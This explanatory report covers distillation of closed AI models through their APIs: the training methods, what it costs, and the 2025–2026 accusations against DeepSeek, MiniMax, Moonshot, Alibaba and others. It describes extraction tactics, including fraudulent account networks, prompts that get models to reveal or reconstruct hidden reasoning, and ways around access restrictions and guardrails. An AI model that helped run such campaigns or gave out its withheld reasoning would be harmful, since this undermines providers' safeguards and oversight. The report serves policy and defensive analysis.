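# Distillation from closed model APIs as a way around withheld weights

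## What does withholding a model's weights protect, and what does it leave open?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many requests, saves the responses, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. Researchers have done this for more than a decade, often with models they own. It became a policy issue because most of the strongest models are now closed, meaning that their developers keep the inner workings secret and sell only the answers. A competitor can buy those answers, train on them, and publish the resulting model for anyone to download.

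The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each consists of an architecture, which is the fixed plan of the calculation, and a vast set of numbers, called weights, that fill in the plan. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well, and then until it does useful work. All of the model's knowledge and skills, including its chemistry and its Python, are in the weights.

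Someone with a copy of the weights needs little else to run the model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied how developers could guard their weights, and listed only computing power and the model's architecture as other things a thief would need. RAND put the computing cost at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of words (three English words make about four tokens). A thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. Training a model costs far more. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which are both old models now.

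Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see the requests or cut off access by closing an account. They can also alter the model. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon, but further training can remove those refusals. The filters that a developer runs on its own servers do not come with the weights. The weights can be copied like any other file. RAND counts one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

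An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only as a service. Developers keep models closed partly for commercial reasons, since the weights are the product of everything spent on training, and partly for safety. If a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a pathogen, its developer may want to watch how people use it and be able to cut them off. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses both abilities. RAND observes that securing particular copies no longer has any value once the weights are public.

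A restraint pledge is a commitment by one or more developers not to publish the weights of models above some level of capability. It binds only those who make it, so other developers may still publish whatever they manage to train.

### What a paying user receives

Withholding a model's weights lets the provider keep control of access to it. Customers reach the model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to the provider's machines and receive responses. The provider can log every request and response, refuse requests, close accounts, or withdraw the model altogether.

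The customer gets text and sometimes token probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. In OpenAI's recipe *Using logprobs* (2023), the API returns the probability of each token the model wrote, along with up to five of the most likely alternatives. This gives anyone studying or imitating the model more information than the text alone, because it shows how likely the alternatives were.

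Access to token probabilities has since narrowed. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, a guide to an older model, customers can get them only with the model's reasoning switched off, and any other request for them returns an error. Customers cannot switch reasoning off on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, according to the company's current documentation. If the old rule still holds, nobody outside OpenAI can get token probabilities from that model.

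The three large American providers also hide the reasoning trace, the text that current models write as they work through a problem before answering. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an API that returns only the final output by default, with summaries of the reasoning on request. OpenAI also offers summaries on request but withholds the trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace from its Claude models. A separate model writes a summary, which newer Claude models omit unless the customer opts in. Customers still pay for the hidden tokens.

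The providers say that preventing distillation is one of their motives. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives this as the reason the company encrypts the reasoning trace, and OpenAI gives the same reason for some of its limits on reusing hidden reasoning.

How much does hiding the trace hold back? On an easy problem, not much. Anthropic's documentation has a worked case in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of the reasoning runs as follows:

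- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the answer is 21

But the visible answer names the method, Euclid's algorithm, and begins to explain the same divisions, so a reader who never saw the summary could still learn how to do it. On hard problems, though, the answer may leave out much more. According to OpenAI's guide, the reasoning for a single response can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Much of a long trace may consist of attempts and checks that don't appear in the answer, so the customer sees the solution without the search that led to it.

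### One response, two uses

Even without the trace, an answer can be worth training on. OpenAI's guide uses a small programming task as its sample request. The user wants a script that takes a matrix written as `[1,2],[3,4],[5,6]` and prints its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) in the same format. A good response might explain that the script should put each row on its own line and then collect the first entries, the second entries and so on, and might follow that with working code:

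```bash
echo "$1" | sed 's/^\[//; s/\]$//; s/\],\[/\n/g' | awk -F, '
  { for (i = 1; i <= NF; i++) col[i] = (NR == 1 ? $i : col[i] "," $i) }
  END { for (i = 1; i <= NF; i++) printf "%s[%s]", (i > 1 ? "," : ""), col[i]
        print "" }'
```

Given the matrix above, the script prints `[1,3,5],[2,4,6]`. Writing it is fiddly for someone who rarely writes such scripts, but much simpler than the work companies now give these models, such as moving a whole codebase into another programming language. In both cases, the user submits a problem and the model returns a worked solution.

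A customer who wanted the script just runs it, but a developer can use the same text to train its own model. The developer pairs the request with the response and adjusts its model's weights so that the request makes the response more likely. It can first test the script on a few other matrices and discard the pair if the output is wrong, so not every response has to be good. The provider can't sell the response without also supplying the training example, because they are the same text.

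A single prompt-response pair teaches a model almost nothing, so developers collect them in bulk. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in his Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the institute's Olmo 3 model had a 20-billion-token set of worked examples, and that developers can build such a set from another model's responses.

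### Teacher and student

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. Lambert traces a narrower meaning of the word to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. He notes that API customers cannot do this because providers do not expose the necessary information. Even probabilities for five alternatives per token cover only a small fraction of a vocabulary of many thousands. People now use "distillation" to mean training on the teacher's text, which Lambert would rather call synthetic data.

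The teacher's outputs can enter at more than one stage of the student's training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes these stages. In pre-training, which comes first, the model gains broad knowledge by learning to predict what comes next in enormous datasets that include much of the public internet. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate particularly good solutions to problems, such as the matrix script above. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts hard problems itself, and training rewards the attempts that succeed.

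A teacher model can write text for pre-training or solutions for fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, it can grade the student's attempts, but the student must generate them itself. Lambert considers this a real limit on distillation, because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, and most of the computation in that training goes into the student's own attempts.

Distillation is not improper in itself. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of doing it by fraud, but also calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method". Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions and chose to publish the weights of those. OpenAI has gone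 further and sold business customers the tools to distil its models into custom versions.

Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms or its rules on who may have access. Companies and officials use various names for this, not all of which mean the same thing. Anthropic writes of "distillation attacks". CNAS uses "adversarial distillation" only when the unauthorised access serves a foreign adversary, or an entity under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction or direction, so the term would not cover an American start-up that broke the same terms.

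### Theft, extraction and borrowed methods

Public debate often conflates distillation with other ways of catching up with a rival. A bill before the US House of Representatives in 2026 is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and its text, as CNAS quotes it, uses the term "model extraction attacks". "Theft" and "extraction" both have more precise meanings, and the differences matter for what keeping weights secret can protect.

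Stealing a model's weights means getting the file that contains them. The thief may break into a server, bribe an employee or plant a device. RAND lists 38 routes that could contribute to obtaining a model's weights, including unpatched software, armed break-in and distillation. A thief who gets the file has the original model, with all its abilities, and can run it as soon as suitable machines are ready. Encryption, guarded buildings and staff vetting help defend against this kind of theft.

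Parameter extraction means working out a model's weights from its answers. Every answer depends on the weights and so carries some information about them, and in principle enough answers would determine them. RAND, which uses the term "model extraction" only for this, reports that researchers recovered the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access. These matrices, which link tokens to the numbers a model calculates with, are a small part of the weights. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how far the approach would go, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

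Distillation neither reveals nor requires the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights, often with a different architecture and size, and resembles the teacher only in its behavior. This makes distillation easier than extracting the teacher's weights, but less exact.

A developer may also copy a rival's methods by reading its papers or hiring one of its engineers, and then train in the same way. Methods are hard to keep secret. RAND points out that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize. But the developer still has to find the data and pay for the computing, and copying the methods transfers none of the rival model's trained abilities. Distillation transfers some of them, because the new model learns from answers that reflect the teacher's training.

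American developers have invested heavily in protecting weights from hackers and disloyal staff, and CNAS argues that distillation bypasses all of this protection because it requires no access to the weights. The protection still helps keep the exact model from thieves. A distiller gets only a student model of uncertain quality, and must first buy the answers and pay for the training. But a developer that has made no pledge against it can publish the student, and nobody can then recall the copies. Anthropic warns that students made without permission are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, and that open release multiplies the danger.

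## How does training on another model's answers pass on its abilities?

A developer can copy much of what a model does without knowing its weights. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) proposed treating a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a second model can learn from examples even if its size or design is different. They suggested that researchers had been slow to explore this because they tended to equate a model's knowledge with its weights, which made it hard to see how that knowledge could move into a different kind of model.

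### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton and colleagues at Google wanted models that cost less to run. Averaging the predictions of many models gives better results than using one, but running them all for every user is expensive. So they trained the expensive system first and then trained a small model to reproduce its outputs.

The models were classifiers, which sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes. In ordinary training, a classifier gets only the right answer for each example, such as "BMW" for a photo of one. Once trained, it gives a probability for every class. A good classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. These relative probabilities contain information about which classes resemble each other that the label "BMW" lacks.

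Unfortunately, the probabilities of wrong answers are often so tiny that they have almost no effect on training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its probability. A classifier first computes a score $z_i$ for each class $i$, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

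$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a photo gets a score of 10 for BMW, 3 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 99.9%, 0.09% and 0.0006%. At a temperature of 5, they are about 75%, 18% and 7%. The order is the same, but the probabilities of the wrong answers are large enough to learn from.

For each example, the teacher produces probabilities $p_i$ at the high temperature and the student produces its own, $q_i$, at the same temperature. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far off it is:

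$$L = -T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i \; - \; \lambda \log q_y^{(T=1)}$$

The first term is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second is the ordinary training loss, where $y$ is the correct class and $\lambda$ is a weight that Hinton and colleagues found worked best when small. The factor $T^2$ compensates for a high temperature, which shrinks the first term's effect on the student's weights by roughly that factor. A developer who doesn't know the correct answers can drop the second term and train on the teacher's outputs alone.

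The method worked well on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained only on the correct labels made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 98.6% of them after the researchers corrected a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. Its training had included the teacher's estimates of how much various 2s and 8s looked like a 3.

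### Distilling from text alone

A language model is also a classifier, with the possible next tokens as its classes, so the same loss can apply at every position in a text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, tried this on machine translation. Writing $s$ for the source sentence, $t_j$ for the word at position $j$ and $t_{<j}$ for the words before it, the word-level loss is:

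$$L_{\text{word}} = -\sum_j \sum_k p(t_j = k \mid s, t_{<j}) \, \log q(t_j = k \mid s, t_{<j})$$

Here, $p$ is the teacher and $q$ is the student. The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which was 50,000 words in the English-German experiment. A developer needs all of those probabilities at every position. It can easily get them from its own teacher, but not from a closed model that returns only a few of the highest probabilities, or none.

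Kim and Rush also tried treating a whole translation as a single choice:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_t p(t \mid s) \, \log q(t \mid s)$$

This sum runs over every possible sentence, so nobody can compute it. They replaced it with a single sentence $\hat{y}$, the most probable translation they could find by beam search, a method that keeps a few of the best partial sentences at each step. The loss then becomes:

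$$L_{\text{seq}} \approx -\log q(\hat{y} \mid s)$$

The student no longer trains on the teacher's probabilities, only on a sentence the teacher wrote, which it treats exactly like a human translation. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes this as ordinary distillation over whole sentences with the temperature approaching zero, so that all the probability falls on the most likely sentence.

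In Kim and Rush's translation experiments, training a student model on the sentences its teacher chose beat word-level matching for English to German, and did about as well for Thai to English. It worked even though the chosen sentence had on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability in the German-English experiments. Their best student ran ten times as fast as its teacher with little loss of quality.

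Developers of modern language models rarely use beam search. They usually let the teacher pick each token at random according to its probability. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, prove that training on the resulting text approximates the original method, because the average adjustment to the student equals the adjustment from matching the teacher's full probabilities. For example, suppose a teacher starts a certain kind of proof by induction 70% of the time and by contradiction 30% of the time. One response shows only one choice, but about 700 in a thousand responses will use induction, and a student trained on all of them will move towards the same proportions.

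A student trained on text therefore learns the same thing with more noise, and more text reduces the noise. The proof assumes that responses are sampled directly from the teacher's distribution. If a provider changes how its model picks tokens, the student will learn the changed behavior.

API access is enough for distillation because the developer needs only prompts, the teacher's responses and an ordinary fine-tuning program. The student can use a different vocabulary from the teacher's, since its own tokenizer can split the teacher's text into tokens.

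### Four uses of a teacher

CNAS lists four ways to use a stronger model in training: generating data, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning data and grading.

One method is to have the teacher model write tasks and solutions. Developers can use the solutions in the student's pre-training or supervised fine-tuning. They can also use the tasks in reinforcement learning, where the student has to find the solutions itself. Anthropic alleges that some of the traffic it detected had this purpose, and that developers wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks.

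Tasks may be the scarcer of the two. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, writes that fine-tuning sets have contained around a million prompts, and that getting them is now often the hardest part. Getting prompts is especially hard when each one needs a working environment, such as a software project with tests, that the developer can reuse for reinforcement learning.

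A teacher can also supply reasoning traces, which are used in supervised fine-tuning and sometimes in earlier training. A language model learns from every token it predicts. If the training text for a hard problem is just "the answer is 21", the student has one useful token to learn from and nothing that shows how to reach the answer. With a trace of several thousand tokens, it can learn to predict each step from the previous ones. Lambert thinks fine-tuning data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning.

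Closed providers hide their models' reasoning traces, so a distiller has to get them some other way. CNAS says that carefully written prompts can still get models to reveal them. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek gave Claude completed responses and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them. A trace made this way may differ from the original model's reasoning, but the student only needs one that leads sensibly from problem to answer.

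In data cleaning, which gets less attention, the teacher reads text that the developer already has and marks duplicates, errors and junk. The developer can do this before pre-training to remove bad web pages, or before fine-tuning, perhaps to find subtle mistakes in worked solutions. The student benefits from the teacher's judgment about what to leave out, even if it trains on none of the teacher's writing.

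Finally, the teacher can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. CNAS points out that it takes much more ability to judge whether a model has translated an entire codebase into another programming language with every feature intact than to check whether 1 + 2 = 3. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria for use in reinforcement learning.

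Lambert doubts that grading has had much effect. He notes that the reported number of samples was very small, and guesses that DeepSeek used them for a small experiment or to get its own grading model started. He also says that grading by language models is messy and developers can't afford to use the strongest models for it. For many math and programming problems they don't need to, because a program can check the final answer or run the code.

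### Why reinforcement learning comes next

A capable developer will probably follow fine-tuning on a teacher's text with reinforcement learning, which serves a different purpose and is easier after distillation.

Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, DeepSeek trained R1 by having the student attempt each problem many times and comparing each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the student learns nothing from that problem.

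Suppose a student model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. With 64 tries, the number DeepSeek used in earlier work, it has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once. If imitating a teacher raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 96%. The student still fails most attempts, but reinforcement learning now usually has at least one correct answer to reinforce.

Developers call this a cold start. Beren, a blogger who works at the AI developer Zyphra, considers it the main use of distilled data, and says the big gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows. He also argues that a teacher is optional. DeepSeek trained a version of R1, called R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning. It was less efficient and behaved somewhat oddly, but it worked. Beren thinks developers more often get stuck on other things, such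 as building varied tasks and checks that the model can't cheat.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek then fine-tuned another model partly on cleaned-up outputs from R1-Zero, trained that model by reinforcement learning, and used its outputs to fine-tune the base model again. In effect, DeepSeek distilled from its own earlier models. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that a developer with access to a stronger closed model would use that model's outputs at the same stage, either alongside its own data or instead of it.

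The team, most of them at the University of Oxford, tested how the two methods combine. They took eight base models, which had been through little beyond pre-training, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained each one by distillation or by reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics problems for both. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters (weights) that had already been through reinforcement learning, except that the smallest student had a smaller teacher. For the five students with at most 3 billion parameters, the team also tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning, but they didn't have enough computing power to do this for the larger ones.

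The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on three mathematics tests, with one attempt per problem.

| Student | Untrained | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
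| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation for seven of the eight models, and combining the two beat either alone for all five models where it was tried. For the three Qwen models, the combination was at most 1.3 points better than reinforcement learning alone, which could easily be chance. The gains for Gemma and Llama were more than 6 points, which is convincing. Those two also started with the lowest scores, as one would expect if distillation mainly helps students that can't yet start improving on their own.

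Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the exception. It tends to answer problems by writing Python code and then making up the output. That output is often right, so reinforcement learning strengthened the behavior. Distillation removed the behavior because the teacher's traces contained no code.

Researchers measure the effects of training with both pass@1, a model's accuracy on one attempt, and pass@k, the probability that it solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@k for a large $k$ shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all. Javaheri and colleagues collected 256 answers per question from some of their models and calculated pass@k for $k$ up to 128. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 more than distillation did, but distillation improved pass@k more at high values of $k$. After distillation, the student could occasionally solve problems that had been beyond it, and reinforcement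 learning then made it solve them more reliably.

The students and teachers in these experiments were all small models, and the students were trained on mathematics. Companies accused of distilling closed models train students that are orders of magnitude larger, for work such as long programming tasks. The experiments give good reason to expect the same training sequence there, but they don't show how large the benefit would be.

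### Covering and seeking

The difference between the two pass@k results has a mathematical explanation. Distillation minimises a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $x$ is a possible response, $p$ the teacher and $q$ the student. Suppose the teacher solves a type of problem with algebra half the time and geometry the other half. A student that always uses algebra gives geometry a probability of zero, which makes the fraction for geometry infinite, and therefore the loss too. To reduce the loss, the student must give some probability to everything the teacher does, including methods it can't carry out properly. Researchers call this mode-covering, where a mode is a peak in the distribution. The student ends up with a wider range of approaches but makes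 more mistakes.

Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse divergence, $D(q \,\|\, p)$. For the student that uses only algebra, this is just $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss becomes large only if the student writes things the teacher would almost never write. A student can therefore keep this loss fairly low by using only one good method, which is called mode-seeking.

Reinforcement learning behaves in the second way. Javaheri and colleagues show that a common form of it, which adds a small bonus for varied responses, is equivalent to minimising the reverse divergence from an imaginary perfect teacher that gives all correct answers the same high probability. A student is rewarded for any correct answer and loses little by ignoring the others, so it tends to concentrate on those it can already find. This helps accuracy but can make rare solutions rarer. Distilling before reinforcement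 learning gives the student more solutions to choose from.

### On-policy distillation

Another weakness of training on a teacher's text is that the student trains only on good text, but when it works alone it has to continue from its own text, mistakes included. Kim and Rush noted that a wrong word early in a translation can lead to more errors later. A student that makes an error on line three of a proof may never have trained on a proof with such an error, let alone on one that shows how to recover.

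Reinforcement learning avoids this because the student trains on its own attempts, but the feedback is sparse. An attempt of 5,000 tokens may earn a single pass or fail, with no indication of which step was at fault. On-policy distillation combines the student's own attempts with detailed feedback. (A policy, in this field, is a model's way of choosing what to do.) The student writes an attempt, and the teacher then gives the probability that it would have assigned to each token. Training makes tokens more likely where the teacher rated them higher than the student did, and less likely where it rated them lower. The loss is the reverse divergence, estimated on text that the student wrote:

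$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\sum_j \log q(x_j \mid x_{<j}) - \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})\right]$$

For this, a developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher didn't write. Someone with the teacher's weights can calculate them for any text, but a customer of a closed API usually can't get them. OpenAI's interface, for example, returns probabilities only for tokens its own model has produced. The customer could submit the student's attempt and ask for a grade or written comments, but that gives much less detail than a probability for every token. The two models' tokens also may not line up if their vocabularies differ.

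Withholding weights therefore offers some protection here, and that protection may become more important. Lambert says developers increasingly use on-policy distillation with several teachers. Those teachers would have to be open-weight models or the developer's own. A closed model could still contribute indirectly if the developer fine-tunes one of its own models on the closed model's text and then uses that model as a teacher.

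The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert reports that two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have struggled to update their training recipes to use the strongest models, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. He suggests that open-weight models may be easier to distil from.

### What a million traces cost

Suppose a developer wants one million reasoning traces averaging 5,000 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens in total. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's strongest public model, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the traces would cost $200,000. Prompts averaging 500 tokens would add $4,000 at the input price of $8 per million.

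The developer could cut the cost of the traces to $100,000 with the 50% discount that Anthropic's *Claude Platform* advertises for batch processing. The same page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at half of Fable's price. But Anthropic also charges for hidden reasoning, so the full-price bill would double to $400,000 if the model used 5,000 tokens of it before each 5,000-token trace. Developers in China can't buy from Anthropic directly, and a reseller may charge a different price.

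Five billion tokens is close to the amount DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Epoch AI estimated that dataset at 6.4 billion tokens, based on 800,000 examples of about 8,000 tokens each. Roughly 600,000 of the examples contained reasoning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a lower estimate, about 4 billion, assuming 5,000 tokens per example. At Fable's full price, a set of 4 to 6.4 billion tokens would cost $160,000 to $256,000. R1's dataset is comparable only in size, because DeepSeek generated the examples with its own models, according to Epoch AI. R1 is also nearly two years old. A set the size of Olmo 3's, 20 billion tokens, would cost $800,000.

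These are small sums for a company that trains large models. Epoch AI estimated that turning DeepSeek's V3 model into R1 cost about $1 million in computing, on top of roughly $5 million for V3's pre-training. Paying people to write the traces would cost far more. Five billion tokens is about 3.75 billion words, which would take nearly 4 million hours to write at 1,000 words an hour. American developers pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren argues that Chinese developers distil from models mainly because it's much cheaper and almost as good.

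The price of the traces doesn't include finding a million good prompts, removing bad responses and running the reinforcement learning afterwards. Using a closed model to grade attempts in that last stage would be much more expensive. Epoch AI estimated that R1's first round of reinforcement learning produced about 2 trillion tokens of attempts, though it had to guess some of the settings from DeepSeek's earlier work. If Claude Fable 5.2 read every attempt once, the input tokens alone would cost $16 million. A developer with a limited budget would do better to buy a small number of grades and train its own grader on them.

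## What was DeepSeek accused of in 2025, and what has been alleged since?

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 and published the weights. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier and had hidden its reasoning traces, partly so that competitors couldn't train on them. DeepSeek also reported that the computing for training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, a strikingly low figure. Distillation from OpenAI's models was one possible explanation, and OpenAI publicly suggested it before the end of the month.

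### The accusations of 2025

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but would not say what the evidence was. Bloomberg reported that in the autumn of 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had seen people they believed to be connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data out through OpenAI's API, and that Microsoft had alerted OpenAI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* treats that interview as a forerunner of the accusations American companies made a year later.

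Microsoft's observation is the most specific of these because it includes a time and a route. But a developer might use an API heavily to collect training data, to run a product, or to compare a rival's model with its own. The prompts would help distinguish these uses, but neither company published any.

In April 2025, the US House Select Committee on China reported that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek employees got around the guardrails on its models to extract reasoning. If true, this would answer the objection that nobody could have copied o1's reasoning traces because OpenAI didn't show them. But the committee relied on OpenAI's word for this, so the allegation was more detailed than before but still came from the same source.

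### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek responded in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1 with the reviewers' questions and the company's answers. DeepSeek said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It said it had trained the base model, V3, on ordinary web pages and e-books, and had not deliberately added text written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers from those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, like any other model trained on the recent internet.

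Outsiders can check DeepSeek's method fairly well. DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone, and other researchers, including the Oxford team, have since improved base models in the same way. So DeepSeek did not need o1's traces to make a model that reasons.

DeepSeek says that the roughly 800,000 examples it used to fine-tune R1 came from its own models, but it has never released the full set. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that a few thousand came from o1, and DeepSeek can't easily prove otherwise without publishing everything. The denial is plausible, but it covers only R1, V3 and the outputs of OpenAI's models. Most of the later allegations concern other models and other teachers.

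### Three disclosures in February 2026

OpenAI renewed its accusation in a memo to the same House committee in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had developed methods to get past OpenAI's access restrictions and harvest outputs systematically. Wildeford adds that OpenAI described Chinese actors trying to recreate the whole process of training a model. Even if OpenAI is right, this doesn't show which model, if any, DeepSeek trained on the outputs, and R1 was already a year old when OpenAI sent the memo.

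The same month, Google's threat intelligence team described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested that the senders wanted to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it had caught the campaign as it happened, but did not name a company.

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its response. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, or about 1%.

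Anthropic also outlined how it attributed the traffic. It matched IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Some of those requests asked Claude for politically safe ways to handle questions about dissidents and party leaders, which few ordinary customers would want in bulk.

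Anthropic says it found MiniMax's distillation campaign while MiniMax was still training the distilled model, and that the campaign's timing fitted MiniMax's public product roadmap. It also says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

This is much more than OpenAI had offered a year before, but readers still have to take it on trust, because Anthropic published no account records and the one prompt it printed only approximates the real ones. Anthropic also had an interest in the matter, since it used the same post to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the claims.

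Exchange counts are also a poor guide to how much a student model could have learned, because exchanges vary so much in length. If responses averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens, somewhat less than the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, which is plausible for responses with a full reasoning trace, the total would be 160 billion. Either amount would be substantial for fine-tuning. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's share would be between 150 million and 1.5 billion tokens, well below the size of R1's fine-tuning set. This fits Lambert's guess that the company was running a small experiment.

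### Alibaba, and a much larger count

The US government took up the accusation in April 2026. In a memo reported by the *Financial Times*, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the White House had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, mainly by entities based in China. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called this pure slander. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as methods of detecting distillation improve.

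In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the e-commerce company that develops the Qwen models, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. It made the claim in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* puts the alleged number of exchanges with Claude at 28.8 million. Anthropic called the operation the largest known attack of its kind on Anthropic, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

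Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the letter. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is common across the industry. Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of distillation.

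That accusation came in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September. The report covers seven Chinese developers, and some of the numbers are far higher than before. The table shows the 2026 counts for which Anthropic has stated a period, with their daily averages.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
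| Alibaba, June letter | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba, September report | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

Alibaba's two periods overlap, so the counts can't be added together. Even if the later count includes all 28.8 million exchanges from the June letter, Anthropic had not previously reported about 122 million of them. Either Alibaba sped up around the time Anthropic accused it, or Anthropic got better at recognising traffic it had missed.

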